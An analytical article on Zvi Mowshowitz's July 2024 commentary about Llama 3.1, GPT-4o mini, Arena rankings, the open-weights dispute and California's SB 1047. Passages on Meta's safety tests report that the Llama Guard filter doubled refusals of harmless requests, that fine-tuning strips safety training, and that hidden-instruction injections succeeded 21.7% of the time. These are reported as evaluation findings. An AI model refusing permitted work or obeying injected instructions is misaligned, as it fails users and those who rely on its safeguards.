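# Zvi Mowshowitz's AI posts of July 2024: Llama 3.1, open weights and SB 1047

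## Mowshowitz's newsletter and the two model releases of July 2024

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who covers artificial intelligence in his Substack newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*. He studied mathematics at Columbia University and has been a professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, a trader and the head of a healthcare start-up. During the COVID-19 pandemic he summarized the news and research for his readers, and by early 2024 he was doing the same for AI full time.

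Mowshowitz numbers his weekly roundups. A typical item quotes someone, often from Twitter, and adds his comment. Recurring headings include "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility" ("mundane utility" is his phrase for ordinary practical usefulness), "Language Models Don't Offer Mundane Utility" and, further down, "They Took Our Jobs" and "The Quest for Sane Regulations". Large events get separate posts. July 2024 began with "AI #71", followed by "AI #72" (11 July), "AI #73" (18 July), the separate post "Llama Llama-3-405B?" (24 July) and "AI #74" (25 July). "AI #75", published on 1 August, covered the last week of July.

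Mowshowitz thinks AI could kill everyone. In a February 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, he argued that AI above a certain level would quickly build still more capable AI, and that almost all possible results would be very bad. He still uses current models eagerly and can welcome a new chatbot, because the danger he fears lies in later, stronger systems.

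A language model consists of its weights (also called parameters), the numbers that training adjusts. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. Some developers release models with open weights, which anyone can download. Meta calls its own "open source", though it keeps the training data and much of the method private. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and users reach it through a chat page or an API, which connects other software to the model, usually for a fee per token. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, which can add skills or remove safety training. Distillation means training a smaller model on a larger model's outputs.

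### Llama 3.1: design, compute and cost

Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024 in three sizes, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Its Llama Team described them in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). All three are dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many rival developers use a "mixture of experts", which processes each token with only some of the parameters and so needs less computation. Meta chose the dense design because it trains more stably. It trained the largest model on 15.6 trillion tokens, up from 1.8 trillion for Llama 2. Roughly half were general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English. Mowshowitz read the paper and found no secret technique. He attributed the results to the model's size, plenty of good data and, presumably, good execution by Meta.

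To choose the model's size, Meta's researchers trained many small models on compute budgets of up to 10^22 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation), found the best size for each budget, and extended the trend to a budget 3,800 times the largest of these. They estimated that the best model for that budget would have 402 billion parameters and be trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, which is close to what they built.

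Anyone can check the compute. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token: two while the model makes its prediction, and four while the training program works out how to adjust the weights. Hence:

6 × (405 × 10^9 parameters) × (15.6 × 10^12 tokens) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

which is the figure Meta gives. The run used up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing about 400 trillion operations a second in the main stage. At that speed the arithmetic comes to some 26 million chip-hours. The model card, as reproduced in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, lists 30.84 million for the 405B model, and the difference presumably went on later training stages and lost time.

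In "AI #74" Mowshowitz put the cost of the run "in the low nine figure range", or somewhat above $100 million. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where his posts also appear, corrected him using the model card. At $2 to $3 an hour, 30.84 million GPU hours cost about $62 million to $93 million. Mowshowitz had said that the real costs were higher, since a developer must also get the equipment, clean the data and build a team. The correction still has some legal relevance because SB 1047, the California AI bill then before the legislature, set thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $100 million, and the run fell short of both.

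### How Mowshowitz judged the 405B model

Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) called the 405B version "the first frontier-level open source AI model". The software developer Simon Willison, in *Introducing Llama 3.1*, thought the benchmarks supported this claim and ranked the model alongside GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic. Mowshowitz wrote in *Llama Llama-3-405B?* that the claim was closer to true than it used to be, but not yet fully true.

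He began with Meta's own scores, a selection of which follows (in per cent, higher is better).

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 (January 2024) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 73.3 | 64.8 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| HumanEval (code) | 89.0 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 73.8 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 51.1 | 41.4 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
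| BFCL (use of software tools) | 88.5 | 88.3 | 80.5 | 90.2 |
| Nexus (use of software tools) | 58.7 | 50.3 | 56.1 | 45.7 |

The 405B model beats the older GPT-4 on all of these tests. GPT-4o narrowly beats it on the first four, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet beats it by eight points on the hard science questions.

Mowshowitz found the set of tests odd. He thought it inexcusable that Meta included a category for long documents but left out Google's Gemini models. Sonnet's results on the two tool-use tests differed so sharply that he did not know what to make of them. He also accused Meta of picking weak competitors to compare with its smaller models. He wrote that Sonnet belonged in the same class as the 70B model, and the 70B looks poor by comparison, scoring 46.7 on GPQA to Sonnet's 59.4.

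That last complaint relied on a guess about Sonnet's size, which Anthropic has never published. Mowshowitz had inferred it from Sonnet's speed and price. When a reader asked how he knew the size, he admitted in "AI #74" that he did not, and he reworded the post. The comparison by price still makes sense for a buyer, but it is a much weaker criticism of Meta's choice of rivals, because Meta could not have known the size either.

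Meta had also paid people to compare answers. Its staff wrote about 7,000 prompts, 60% of them hard, and kept them from the teams building the model. Annotators compared two answers to each prompt on a seven-point scale, and a model won only if its answer was rated "better" or "much better". The 405B model was about level with the older GPT-4 and had mixed results against GPT-4o and Sonnet. It beat Sonnet on English prompts but trailed it on coding and reasoning. Mowshowitz read the charts as a robust win for GPT-4o and a poor showing for Sonnet, but said he would keep using Sonnet as his main model. He was already discounting the votes of ordinary raters, and he relayed a worry that people may become unable to tell which of two models is smarter and start judging them on something else.

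The model did better on other leaderboards. It scored well on SEAL, run by the data company Scale AI, and came second to Sonnet on ZeroEval. Mowshowitz noted that he received far fewer user reports than he had for new versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. One user compared the model to Linux on the desktop, with many of the features but few people choosing it for real work. Another found it only slightly better than the 70B model. People who experimented with the base model, the version before Meta trained it to act as an assistant, were delighted with it.

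Mowshowitz turned last to prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the price serves as a probability. Traders gave the 405B model a 29% chance of topping Arena and a 74% chance of beating the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, then in fifth place. Arena ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. The prices implied a 45% chance that the model would score between GPT-4 Turbo and the leader, a range of only 30 points (1257 to 1287). Mowshowitz thought 45% was a lot for such a narrow range, and he considered first place unlikely given Meta's own human comparisons.

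Mowshowitz thought Meta had the best open model in the world, but that it was behind GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He called it a "4-level" model, meaning roughly as capable as GPT-4, so the release did not alarm him, whatever he thought of Meta's safety tests. People who just wanted a chatbot or an API had little reason to choose it. The reasons to use it were things the closed companies would not offer: privacy, independence from a supplier, the base model, or permission to do what OpenAI and Anthropic forbid. The most important use was training other models. Meta had just changed its licence to let developers use Llama's outputs for this, and Mowshowitz expected the 405B model to be used mainly to train other models, while most people fine-tuned smaller ones.

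An example from June 2025 only partly fits his view. Willison reported on Shisa V2 405B, which its developers described as the strongest language model ever made in Japan. They had built it by further training Llama 3.1 405B itself.

By "AI #75", Arena had ranked the 405B model about halfway between Llama's 70B model and GPT-4o. This was roughly where Mowshowitz had expected it, and the 29% bet on first place failed. The post also covered another benchmark, one he thought was measuring "something real and important", whose results fit his verdict less well. Sonnet and Llama 3.1 were arguably alone in its top tier, with GPT-4o a tier below.

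His commenters raised two more objections. One noted that the hosting company Fireworks sold the 405B model at $3 per million tokens for input or output, while Sonnet cost $3 for input and $15 for output. Price was therefore a reason to use Llama through an API, though the commenter granted that every host was slower. The other objection concerned a test by the software company Wolfram, in which models turn English specifications into Wolfram's programming language. In "AI #74" Mowshowitz had called the test's ranking weird because it put GPT-4 above GPT-4o, but he still thought it was testing something real. A commenter reported that Wolfram had since updated the ranking and that the 405B model was first. The test covers only one programming language, but Mowshowitz's earlier remark made the result hard for him to dismiss.

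Later benchmark results mostly support Mowshowitz's view of how Llama 3.1 405B compares with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but "behind GPT-4o" was too harsh on raw ability. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* gives the model 128 points, the same as GPT-4o and two fewer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The index leaves out much of what the users he cited complained about, such as a weaker API and no ability to read images.

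### GPT-4o mini and the price of an answer

Five days before Llama 3.1, OpenAI released a small closed model that was in some ways the bigger surprise. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) reports that the model scored 82.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 77.9% for Google's Gemini Flash and 73.8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku. OpenAI published nothing about the architecture but, according to *Mini but Mighty*, told reporters that the model was about the same size as Gemini Flash, Claude Haiku and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

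The price drew most of the attention. At the prices Mowshowitz listed in "AI #74", a developer who sends a model 3 million tokens and gets 1 million back would pay the following amounts.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $0.15 | $0.60 | $1.05 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | $0.25 | $1.25 | $2.00 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (estimate) | $3 | $7 | $16.00 |
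| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $3 | $15 | $24.00 |
| GPT-4o | $5 | $15 | $30.00 |

The $3 and $7 in the table's Llama row are estimates from a developer Mowshowitz quoted, who used his own cloud bills to work out what a host would need to charge to make a small profit. Anyone may host an open model, so it has no single price, and Mowshowitz found output prices from under $3 to $35 per million tokens. At the Fireworks price, the same job costs $12, half of Sonnet's bill, which illustrates the commenter's objection. GPT-4o was also half price for customers willing to submit work in batches and wait, which lowers its bill to $15, just under the Llama estimate.

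GPT-4o mini costs about a twenty-ninth as much as GPT-4o. Mowshowitz thought it might matter more in practice than Sonnet or the 405B model if it was as good as its Arena rank implied. One developer he follows had found it better than Haiku on private tests and, with careful prompting, almost able to replace GPT-4o. Mowshowitz wrote that it made almost all past models obsolete, except for customers who distrusted OpenAI or wanted more freedom than its rules allow.

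He added that no existing model, including GPT-4o mini, was likely to be a good choice a year later, and certainly not after two. He was right. In December 2026, Epoch AI ranks the 405B model 169th of 248, with 128 points to the leader's 173. In *GPT-4o mini*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis marks that model deprecated and recommends GPT-5 mini.

### Why he came to distrust Arena

By 25 July, GPT-4o mini ranked second on Arena, above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Mowshowitz asked his Twitter followers about the ranking, and they generally didn't believe it and thought it mainly discredited Arena. He doubted that anyone had rigged the vote. He guessed that OpenAI had tuned the model for Arena, or for something correlated with doing well there, and wondered whether that was a good proxy for what users want.

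Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from paired contests. On the chess-like scale that Arena uses, the chance that voters prefer model A to model B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

A lead of 30 points, the full width of the window in the July betting, means that the higher-rated model wins about 54% of the votes. A lead of 5 points means 50.7%. In "AI #75" Mowshowitz complained that Arena had Sonnet only 5 points above Google's Gemini Advanced, a gap he said nobody took seriously. When scores are this close, a slight change in tone or layout that pleases voters can move a model several places, even if it doesn't improve the model's reasoning. He cited Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. He thought Arena was still useful, but he would no longer want to settle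 a bet on its rankings a year ahead.

Nine months later, a large study described much of the mechanism. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million Arena contests among 243 models from 42 developers and found that Arena let a few companies test unreleased versions in private and publish only the scores they liked. Meta had tried 27 versions before Llama 4. Picking the best of many inflates a score even if the versions are equally good, because each score contains some luck. For example, if luck typically moves a score by 10 points, the best of 27 equal versions will on average score about 20 points too high, which is two thirds of the July window.

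Private testing and frequent appearances also give a company data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. They also trained a model on mixes with different shares of Arena data. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test drawn from the same kind of prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This is the best evidence that a developer can train for Arena in particular, but because ArenaHard was built to resemble Arena, it doesn't show how much the model improved at anything else.

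Most of the team worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena and had begun asking questions when it thought one of them appeared too seldom. The team disclosed this conflict of interest, but the count of Meta's versions and the training experiment don't depend on it. They asked Arena to publish every score, limit private versions (to three per company at a time, for example) and show models to voters more evenly. Willison knew that companies previewed models on Arena anonymously, but wrote that the scale surprised him.

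None of this proves that OpenAI tuned GPT-4o mini for Arena in 2024, but one detail in the launch announcement is suggestive. OpenAI said that mini beat GPT-4 on Arena, and explained in a footnote that this result was for "an earlier version" of mini. OpenAI therefore had at least one Arena result for a version other than the one it was releasing. It did not say how many others it tried, if any.

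The facts are clearer for Llama 4. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena, different from the one that people could download. Arena's operators, in a statement that Willison reproduced, said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests for public inspection, added the downloadable version and tightened their rules. A Meta speaker, whom Willison also quoted, said it had been "relatively easy" to produce a Maverick that could rank high, and that the released version, which had no such tuning, ranked lower. The speaker's example of a great model that was nowhere near the top was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the successor of the model that Mowshowitz had kept using in July 2024 while mini outranked it.

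## The dispute over releasing model weights

On the day Meta released Llama 3.1, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter titled "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He made the same case in an interview with the newsletter writer Rowan Cheung. His main example was Linux, the free operating system whose code anyone can read and change. Big technology companies once spent heavily on their own closed versions of an older system, Unix. Developers took up Linux because it was cheaper and they could alter it, and it eventually became more capable and more secure than the closed versions. It now runs most cloud servers and, through Android, most phones. Zuckerberg expected AI to follow the same course, with Llama as the standard for everyone to build on.

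An open model gives its users control. A hospital, for example, can run Llama on its own machines without sending patients' records to another company, and can train it further on its own data. No supplier can change the model, raise its price or withdraw it. The policy writer Dean Ball added in *Llama 3.1 and the "Path Forward"* that outside researchers could now do safety research on a frontier model with full access to its internals. Zuckerberg also said that running the 405B model costs about half as much as running GPT-4o. Alyssa Vance, whom Mowshowitz quoted, laughed at this figure because it holds only for a company with millions of dollars of hardware, a full-time engineering team and dozens of users at every hour of the day.

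Zuckerberg was open about what Meta gained. For years, Apple's rules and fees had limited what Meta could offer on iPhones, and he did not want Meta's AI products to depend on a rival's closed model in the same way. Giving Llama away would cost little because Meta doesn't make its money by selling access to models. Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* interprets the motive similarly, as a way for Meta to speed up its own work and undercut its rivals without hurting its advertising business.

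On safety, Zuckerberg separated unintentional harm from intentional harm. Unintentional harm, as he described it, ranges from bad medical advice to models that copy themselves or pursue some goal to humanity's detriment. He thought open models were safer in this respect because more people can inspect them. As for intentional harm, he argued that if everyone has similar models, governments and large companies can hold off small bad actors because they have more computing power. He thought hostile states would steal closed models anyway, since a model fits on a thumb drive and most technology companies guard theirs poorly. Closing the models, he argued, would therefore leave them with a few big companies and America's adversaries, while start-ups and universities went without.

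### Mowshowitz's replies

Mowshowitz called the letter a rehash of old arguments and considered deleting his detailed answer to it. In the best part of that answer, he contrasts AI with Linux. People who run insecure Linux servers suffer most of the damage themselves, so they want roughly as much safety as everyone else does, and they can fix a fault after it does harm. But someone running a dangerous AI may be willing to put other people at risk.

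This is right about AI but gives Linux too much credit. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of Linux-based cameras and routers and used them to knock major websites offline. The owners hardly noticed and had little reason to fix their devices. Open code did not help much when the attacks harmed other people, so the example strengthens Mowshowitz's argument about incentives but undermines his contrast between Linux and AI.

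He also objected that Zuckerberg's two categories leave out harm that arises when everyone follows their own incentives. For example, companies might hand more and more decisions to AI agents because their competitors do. Each company would be acting sensibly, yet people could end up with less control than any of them wanted. Zuckerberg's definition of unintentional harm technically covers this, but his remedy of inspecting a model for flaws doesn't help when the harm comes from competition among the model's users.

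Mowshowitz wrongly complained that Zuckerberg did not mention catastrophic or existential risk, which the letter includes among its examples of unintentional harm. Mowshowitz could fairly have complained that Zuckerberg gave the subject only a sentence or two and offered no answer beyond transparency.

Zuckerberg's evidence on the balance of power was Meta's experience of policing its social networks. Mowshowitz answered that Meta copes because it has better tools than its attackers, and that it would lose this advantage if both sides had equal tools. This doesn't quite answer Zuckerberg's argument, which relies on defenders having more computing power, not better models. Mowshowitz asked why extra computing power should decide such contests, but he gave no reason to think it wouldn't.

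The answer probably depends on the attack. A company that filters spam can check every message and survive some mistakes, but with a biological weapon, one success may be enough. In July 2024, Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, made the related point that even if AI helps to protect infrastructure, human bodies remain about as vulnerable as they are now.

Mowshowitz's strongest objection is that nobody can take back weights once they are published. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade, an AI safety research group, considered this the biggest difference between Llama and GPT-4o, which customers could also fine-tune. OpenAI can shut down a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o that someone is using for crime, but Meta can't do the same with Llama. People can also make published weights more capable as new techniques appear. In February 2025 the s1 project showed that training on about 1,000 worked examples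 could turn an ordinary open model into one that reasons at length. Tests in July 2024 could not have measured what that technique would add to Llama.

That permanence is also much of what customers want. One of Mowshowitz's commenters suggested that Meta could provide most of the benefits through a cheap, permissive API and a pledge never to delete customers' models. Another replied that nobody could rely on such a pledge, because Meta might change its chief executive or receive a legal order. The first commenter conceded that this argument was stronger than it had seemed.

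Lennart Heim, an AI governance researcher, agreed with Mowshowitz about theft. He thought the release was beneficial but rejected this part of the letter. Heim wrote that a thief keeps a stolen model secret and exploits it, while publication gives it to everyone, including criminals who could never have stolen it. He also thought weights were easier to guard than code or ideas because the files are so large. At two bytes per parameter, the 405B model takes up 810 gigabytes. That fits on a large thumb drive, but sending it over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes 18 hours, which gives a company a chance to notice.

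Zuckerberg's conclusion also fit poorly with his own premise. If thieves will get every model, Mowshowitz wrote, that is a reason to prepare to stop dangerous models before anyone builds them. Zuckerberg had a better argument that he did not use in 2024, which is that rivals can learn from a closed model's outputs by distillation, without stealing anything. By August 2026 he was publicly defending distillation, while the Trump administration promised to crack down on Chinese companies that used it on American models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026).

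Mowshowitz was most scornful of the idea that America could keep its lead by giving its best models away. He called it "Obvious Nonsense" but argued this point less than his others. A commenter defended Zuckerberg's logic, saying open systems might help American developers more than Chinese ones even if both gained. This is a factual question, and neither side offered data.

Mowshowitz thought Zuckerberg had contradicted himself by writing both that Meta could give Llama away because others had models nearly as good, and that Meta needed Llama to avoid depending on others. The same commenter pointed out that both can be true if the other good models are closed. Mowshowitz also speculated that Zuckerberg was acting out of ego, and presented this as a worry.

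Mowshowitz was more convincing when he rejected the choice between having open models and having none. Hardly anyone proposed to ban them altogether, and he had "zero problem" with the 70B release. He wanted to settle whether to limit how capable an open model may be at a given time, and whether open models should follow the same safety rules as others.

### Meta's safety tests

Others can remove an open model's safety training with little effort. Mowshowitz concluded that a developer who publishes weights is also releasing every version that people can easily make from them. He thought testers should get the model without its safeguards, and ideally the ability to fine-tune it and add tools, because attackers will have all of that. In "AI #74" he added that developers should expect others to fill any deliberate gaps in an open model's knowledge.

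Meta had tested for uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what someone attempting harm could do without it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a cyberattack study with 62 volunteers from Meta's staff, half experts and half novices. Each attempted a simulated hacking challenge with only the internet, then a different one of similar difficulty with both the internet and the 405B model. Neither group did significantly better with the model.

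In the chemical and biological study, pairs of participants had six hours to plan a fictitious attack. Some pairs had only the internet, while others also had Llama with web search, scientific papers and software tools. Specialists scored the plans, and the difference in scores was again not significant.

Mowshowitz would count these results only if the testers had a deliberately unsafe version of Llama, "and even then only partially". He was right about the safeguards but overlooked that the second study gave participants tools. The cyber study also had weaknesses he didn't mention. Everyone used the model in the second round, so practice or tiredness could have distorted the comparison. With 31 people in each group, a before-and-after test has at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about half a standard deviation or larger, so the study could easily have missed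 a modest benefit.

Mowshowitz was puzzled by Meta's results on spear phishing, in which an attacker uses personal details to trick a particular person into compromising their own security. A language model used as the judge rated 24% of the 70B model's attempts as successful, but only 14% of the much larger 405B model's. He wondered whether the judge was the 70B model. It was, and Meta had also used it to simulate the victims.

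*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta's separate paper on cybersecurity tests, gives 250 test cases for each model. With samples of that size, a ten-point gap would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But the result may show only that the 70B model gives high persuasiveness scores to its own style. The researchers did compare the judge's scores with those of four people on a small sample and found a strong correlation (0.89).

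The comparison with other models matters more for the decision to release. The judge rated GPT-4 Turbo and Alibaba's Qwen 2 significantly more successful than the 405B model. Attackers could already download Qwen 2's weights, so on this test Llama gave them nothing better.

Meta's other results mostly concern developers who want to keep their products safe. Under certain prompts, the 405B model carried out malicious code 10.4% of the time, compared with 3.8% for the 70B model, and attempts to covertly insert hostile instructions worked 21.7% of the time. Meta also released Llama Guard 3, a small model that filters requests and answers, though someone who wants a dangerous answer will leave it off. The filter cut violations by 65% on average, but with full filtering in English the 405B model refused about twice as many harmless requests.

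Mowshowitz was at least 99% confident that the 405B model was safe enough, a judgment he based on experience with other models of GPT-4's ability, not on Meta's tests. He thought the release was fine and directly good for the world, unless one cared a great deal about America's lead over its rivals. But the policy behind it dismayed him. He took Zuckerberg to be promising to publish ever stronger models until someone stopped him. He expected that one of them would eventually be catastrophically dangerous, that tests like Meta's would probably miss the danger, and that nobody could take the model back. If Zuckerberg had accepted some limit, even a distant one, Mowshowitz would have called the whole thing good.

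In the letter, Zuckerberg neither explicitly promises to publish every future model, whatever the danger, nor names a point at which he would stop. Mowshowitz conceded that the letter's absolutism might be rhetoric that Zuckerberg could drop when he had something he wanted to hold back.

Two weeks later Mowshowitz also softened his own absolute position. In *AI #76*, under his roundups' recurring heading "Open Weights Are Unsafe and Nothing Can Fix This", he discussed TAR, a method whose developers reported safeguards that survived thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. He thought a robust version would not answer every concern but would be "a hell of a start".

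### Positions between the two

Several people Mowshowitz cited supported open models within limits. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who had eagerly awaited the 405B model, praised its release but warned that publishing a frontier model would soon be irresponsible. The Carnegie Endowment, a policy institute, reported a growing consensus that some future models might need restricted release. Mowshowitz agreed with all seven of its points but doubted that the loudest advocates of open weights would accept any compromise.

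Ngo thought open models should ideally stay a year or two behind the best closed ones, so that the world could prepare for dangerous new capabilities before everyone had access to them. He thought this was already happening and needed no law. If open models caught up, he would favour a fixed, compulsory disclosure period, during which defenders could use a new model before its weights were released.

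He took the idea from Sam Marks, who had adapted it from computer security. A researcher who breaks a widely used code first warns those affected and gives them time to fix it (90 days in one of Marks's examples) before publishing the details. Marks's *Thoughts on open source AI* proposed that evaluators test a new model with fine-tuning, outside tools and access to the best closed model. They would disclose any serious new dangers, and the developer could publish the weights once society had defences against them. Unlike the security researcher, the developer could not set a deadline, and would have to wait even if the defences took ten years to build.

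Marks liked that his proposal adapts to the facts. If the dangers are imaginary, the developer tests the model and releases it, and if there is no defence, the rule amounts to a ban. A commenter thought it would become a ban anyway, since no evaluator could rule out every new harm and nobody would have much incentive to certify that a model was safe. Ngo's fixed period solves the problem of delay, but the weights come out on schedule even if the defences aren't ready. Marks himself only about half endorsed his proposal. He mainly doubted whether a few evaluators could foresee what millions of users would discover.

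The US government also took a middle position. On 30 July 2024 the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, recommended that the government not restrict open weights for now, but monitor the risks and keep the option of restricting some models later. The agency agreed with Mowshowitz that safeguards for closed models do not work reliably on open ones, and added that researchers knew little about how well the alternatives worked. He and the NTIA therefore disagreed little about the models of July 2024.

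### Open models since July 2024

A year after his letter, Zuckerberg introduced the limit that Mowshowitz had wanted. In a statement on "personal superintelligence", he said that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*. In August 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, which can run on a personal computer, but offered the stronger Muse Spark 1.2 through developer access instead. Zuckerberg still argued for open models in the essay accompanying the release. Mowshowitz's hope that the absolutism of 2024 was empty talk proved better founded than his fear, although commercial reasons may have influenced Meta as much as safety did.

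Zuckerberg had expected Llama to become the most advanced model in the industry from 2025, but Llama 4 disappointed, and Chinese companies took the lead in open models. His broader claim that open models would stay close to closed ones has held up better. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that open models trailed by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. SemiAnalysis averaged four benchmarks, with the best result of the period set to 100. Llama 3.1 405B scored 86 and GPT-4o scored 95.5. DeepSeek's open V3 reached 94.1 in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out.

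DeepSeek trained V3 from scratch with a different design, so China's progress did not depend on Llama's weights. This counts against Mowshowitz's guess that helping America's rivals would be the release's largest effect. Meta's detailed paper may still have helped those rivals. Ball quoted the AI writer Nathan Lambert's estimate that the paper alone might have advanced open AI development by three to nine months.

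In July 2026 Willison wrote that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had shown that open models could compete with the best closed ones. In February, *Beyond the Binary* had said that the gap had narrowed but remained. If Willison is right, open models now lag by less than the year or two Ngo wanted. That is close to the situation in which Ngo said he would favour a compulsory disclosure period.

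Many of Silicon Valley's biggest companies signed a letter supporting open weights that summer, but Anthropic did not. *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) presents a tradeoff that both sides would recognize, in which open weights may be the only way for people to own their AI but also remove the gatekeeper who could stop a criminal from using it. In *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), Mowshowitz added "Frontier Models" to his old heading, making it "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". The new heading is closer to what he had argued about Llama 3.1.

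Mowshowitz predicted that Llama 3.1 would not cause a catastrophe, and nobody has publicly traced one to it. Smaller harms are harder to rule out, because Meta cannot see what people do with private copies. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built an intelligence tool on Llama, but they had used an older, much smaller version from the Llama 2 generation.

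## SB 1047 and the campaign against it

Mowshowitz wanted a rule limiting how capable an open model could be, and in July 2024 California's legislature was considering a bill, SB 1047, that might have worked as one. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced it in February, and the state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The Assembly's privacy committee rewrote much of the bill in June, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists one more amended version, dated 3 July, before the August changes. The July dispute was about the 3 July version, which was stricter than the one Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September.

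### What the bill required in July 2024

The bill applied to "covered models". Until 2027, a model was covered if its developer used more than 10^26 FLOP to train it and that amount of compute would have cost over $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. Anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP to fine-tune a covered model was responsible for the resulting model, which was also covered. The law firm Orrick (2024) noted on 19 July that no publicly disclosed model had yet passed the compute threshold.

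Llama 3.1 405B fell short of both thresholds; its training used 38% of the compute required. Dean Ball's example, Cygnet, was much smaller. The safety start-up Gray Swan made it by modifying Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to resist attempts to extract harmful answers. Training the original model took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 1% of the compute threshold, so neither company would have had a developer's duties for Cygnet. If Gray Swan modified a future covered Llama in the same way, its version would count as a "covered model derivative", and the duties would stay with Meta.

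*SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes those duties. Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to name the tests the developer would rely on, address changes others might make to the model, and state the conditions for a shutdown. The shutdown duty covered the training run, the model, and any copies the developer controlled, but not copies that others had downloaded.

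Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm" and add reasonable safeguards. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling such a harm remained. A senior officer had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury within 30 days of release and every year afterwards. Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident, and from 2028 they would need a certificate from an accredited outside auditor.

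SB 1047 defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a serious or violent felony if a person did it. Other grave harms of comparable severity also counted.

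The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of such harm. The drafters specified only that this phrase did not mean full or practical certainty. They had already softened the requirement. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, the original bill required a developer seeking an exemption to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had hazardous capabilities.

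A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would receive the protocols and certificates, issue guidance, accredit auditors and, from 2027, reset the compute thresholds. A five-member board would supervise it. Employees could take concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, and developers would be barred from stopping them. Orrick pointed out that this protection was wider than the rest of the bill, because an employee could report a dangerous model of any size.

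The Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction, for damages on behalf of injured people and, if there was harm or an imminent threat to public safety, for an order to shut the model down. Under the June amendments, the maximum fine was 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model with $150 million in such costs, the maximum fines would be $15 million and $45 million. After a disaster, the damages would be far larger than the fines.

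### Timothy Lee's case: a modified Llama

The journalist Timothy Lee argued that the bill, as it stood in July, would probably discourage companies from publishing the weights of covered models. Mowshowitz, whom Lee had interviewed for the article, disagreed but called the article clearly the best sceptical piece so far. His reply in "AI #75" goes through what would have to happen before Meta was liable. Suppose Meta trains a future Llama above both thresholds, adds safeguards and publishes the weights. Someone then strips out the safeguards and uses the model for cyberattacks.

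SB 1047 would cover both the model and altered copies of it. Responsibility would pass to the person who altered the model only if they had used 3 × 10^25 FLOP or more. At Llama 3.1's chip prices, that much fine-tuning costs roughly $49 million to $73 million. Removing safety training costs a tiny fraction of that, so Meta would still be responsible for practically every misused copy. Mowshowitz thought that was right, given his view of what a release includes.

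Most cyberattacks would not be critical harms. A gang that used the model to steal $50 million from shops would fall short of the $500 million threshold, and shops are probably not critical infrastructure either. Related incidents count together, so a long campaign against the state's hospitals might reach the threshold even if no single attack came close.

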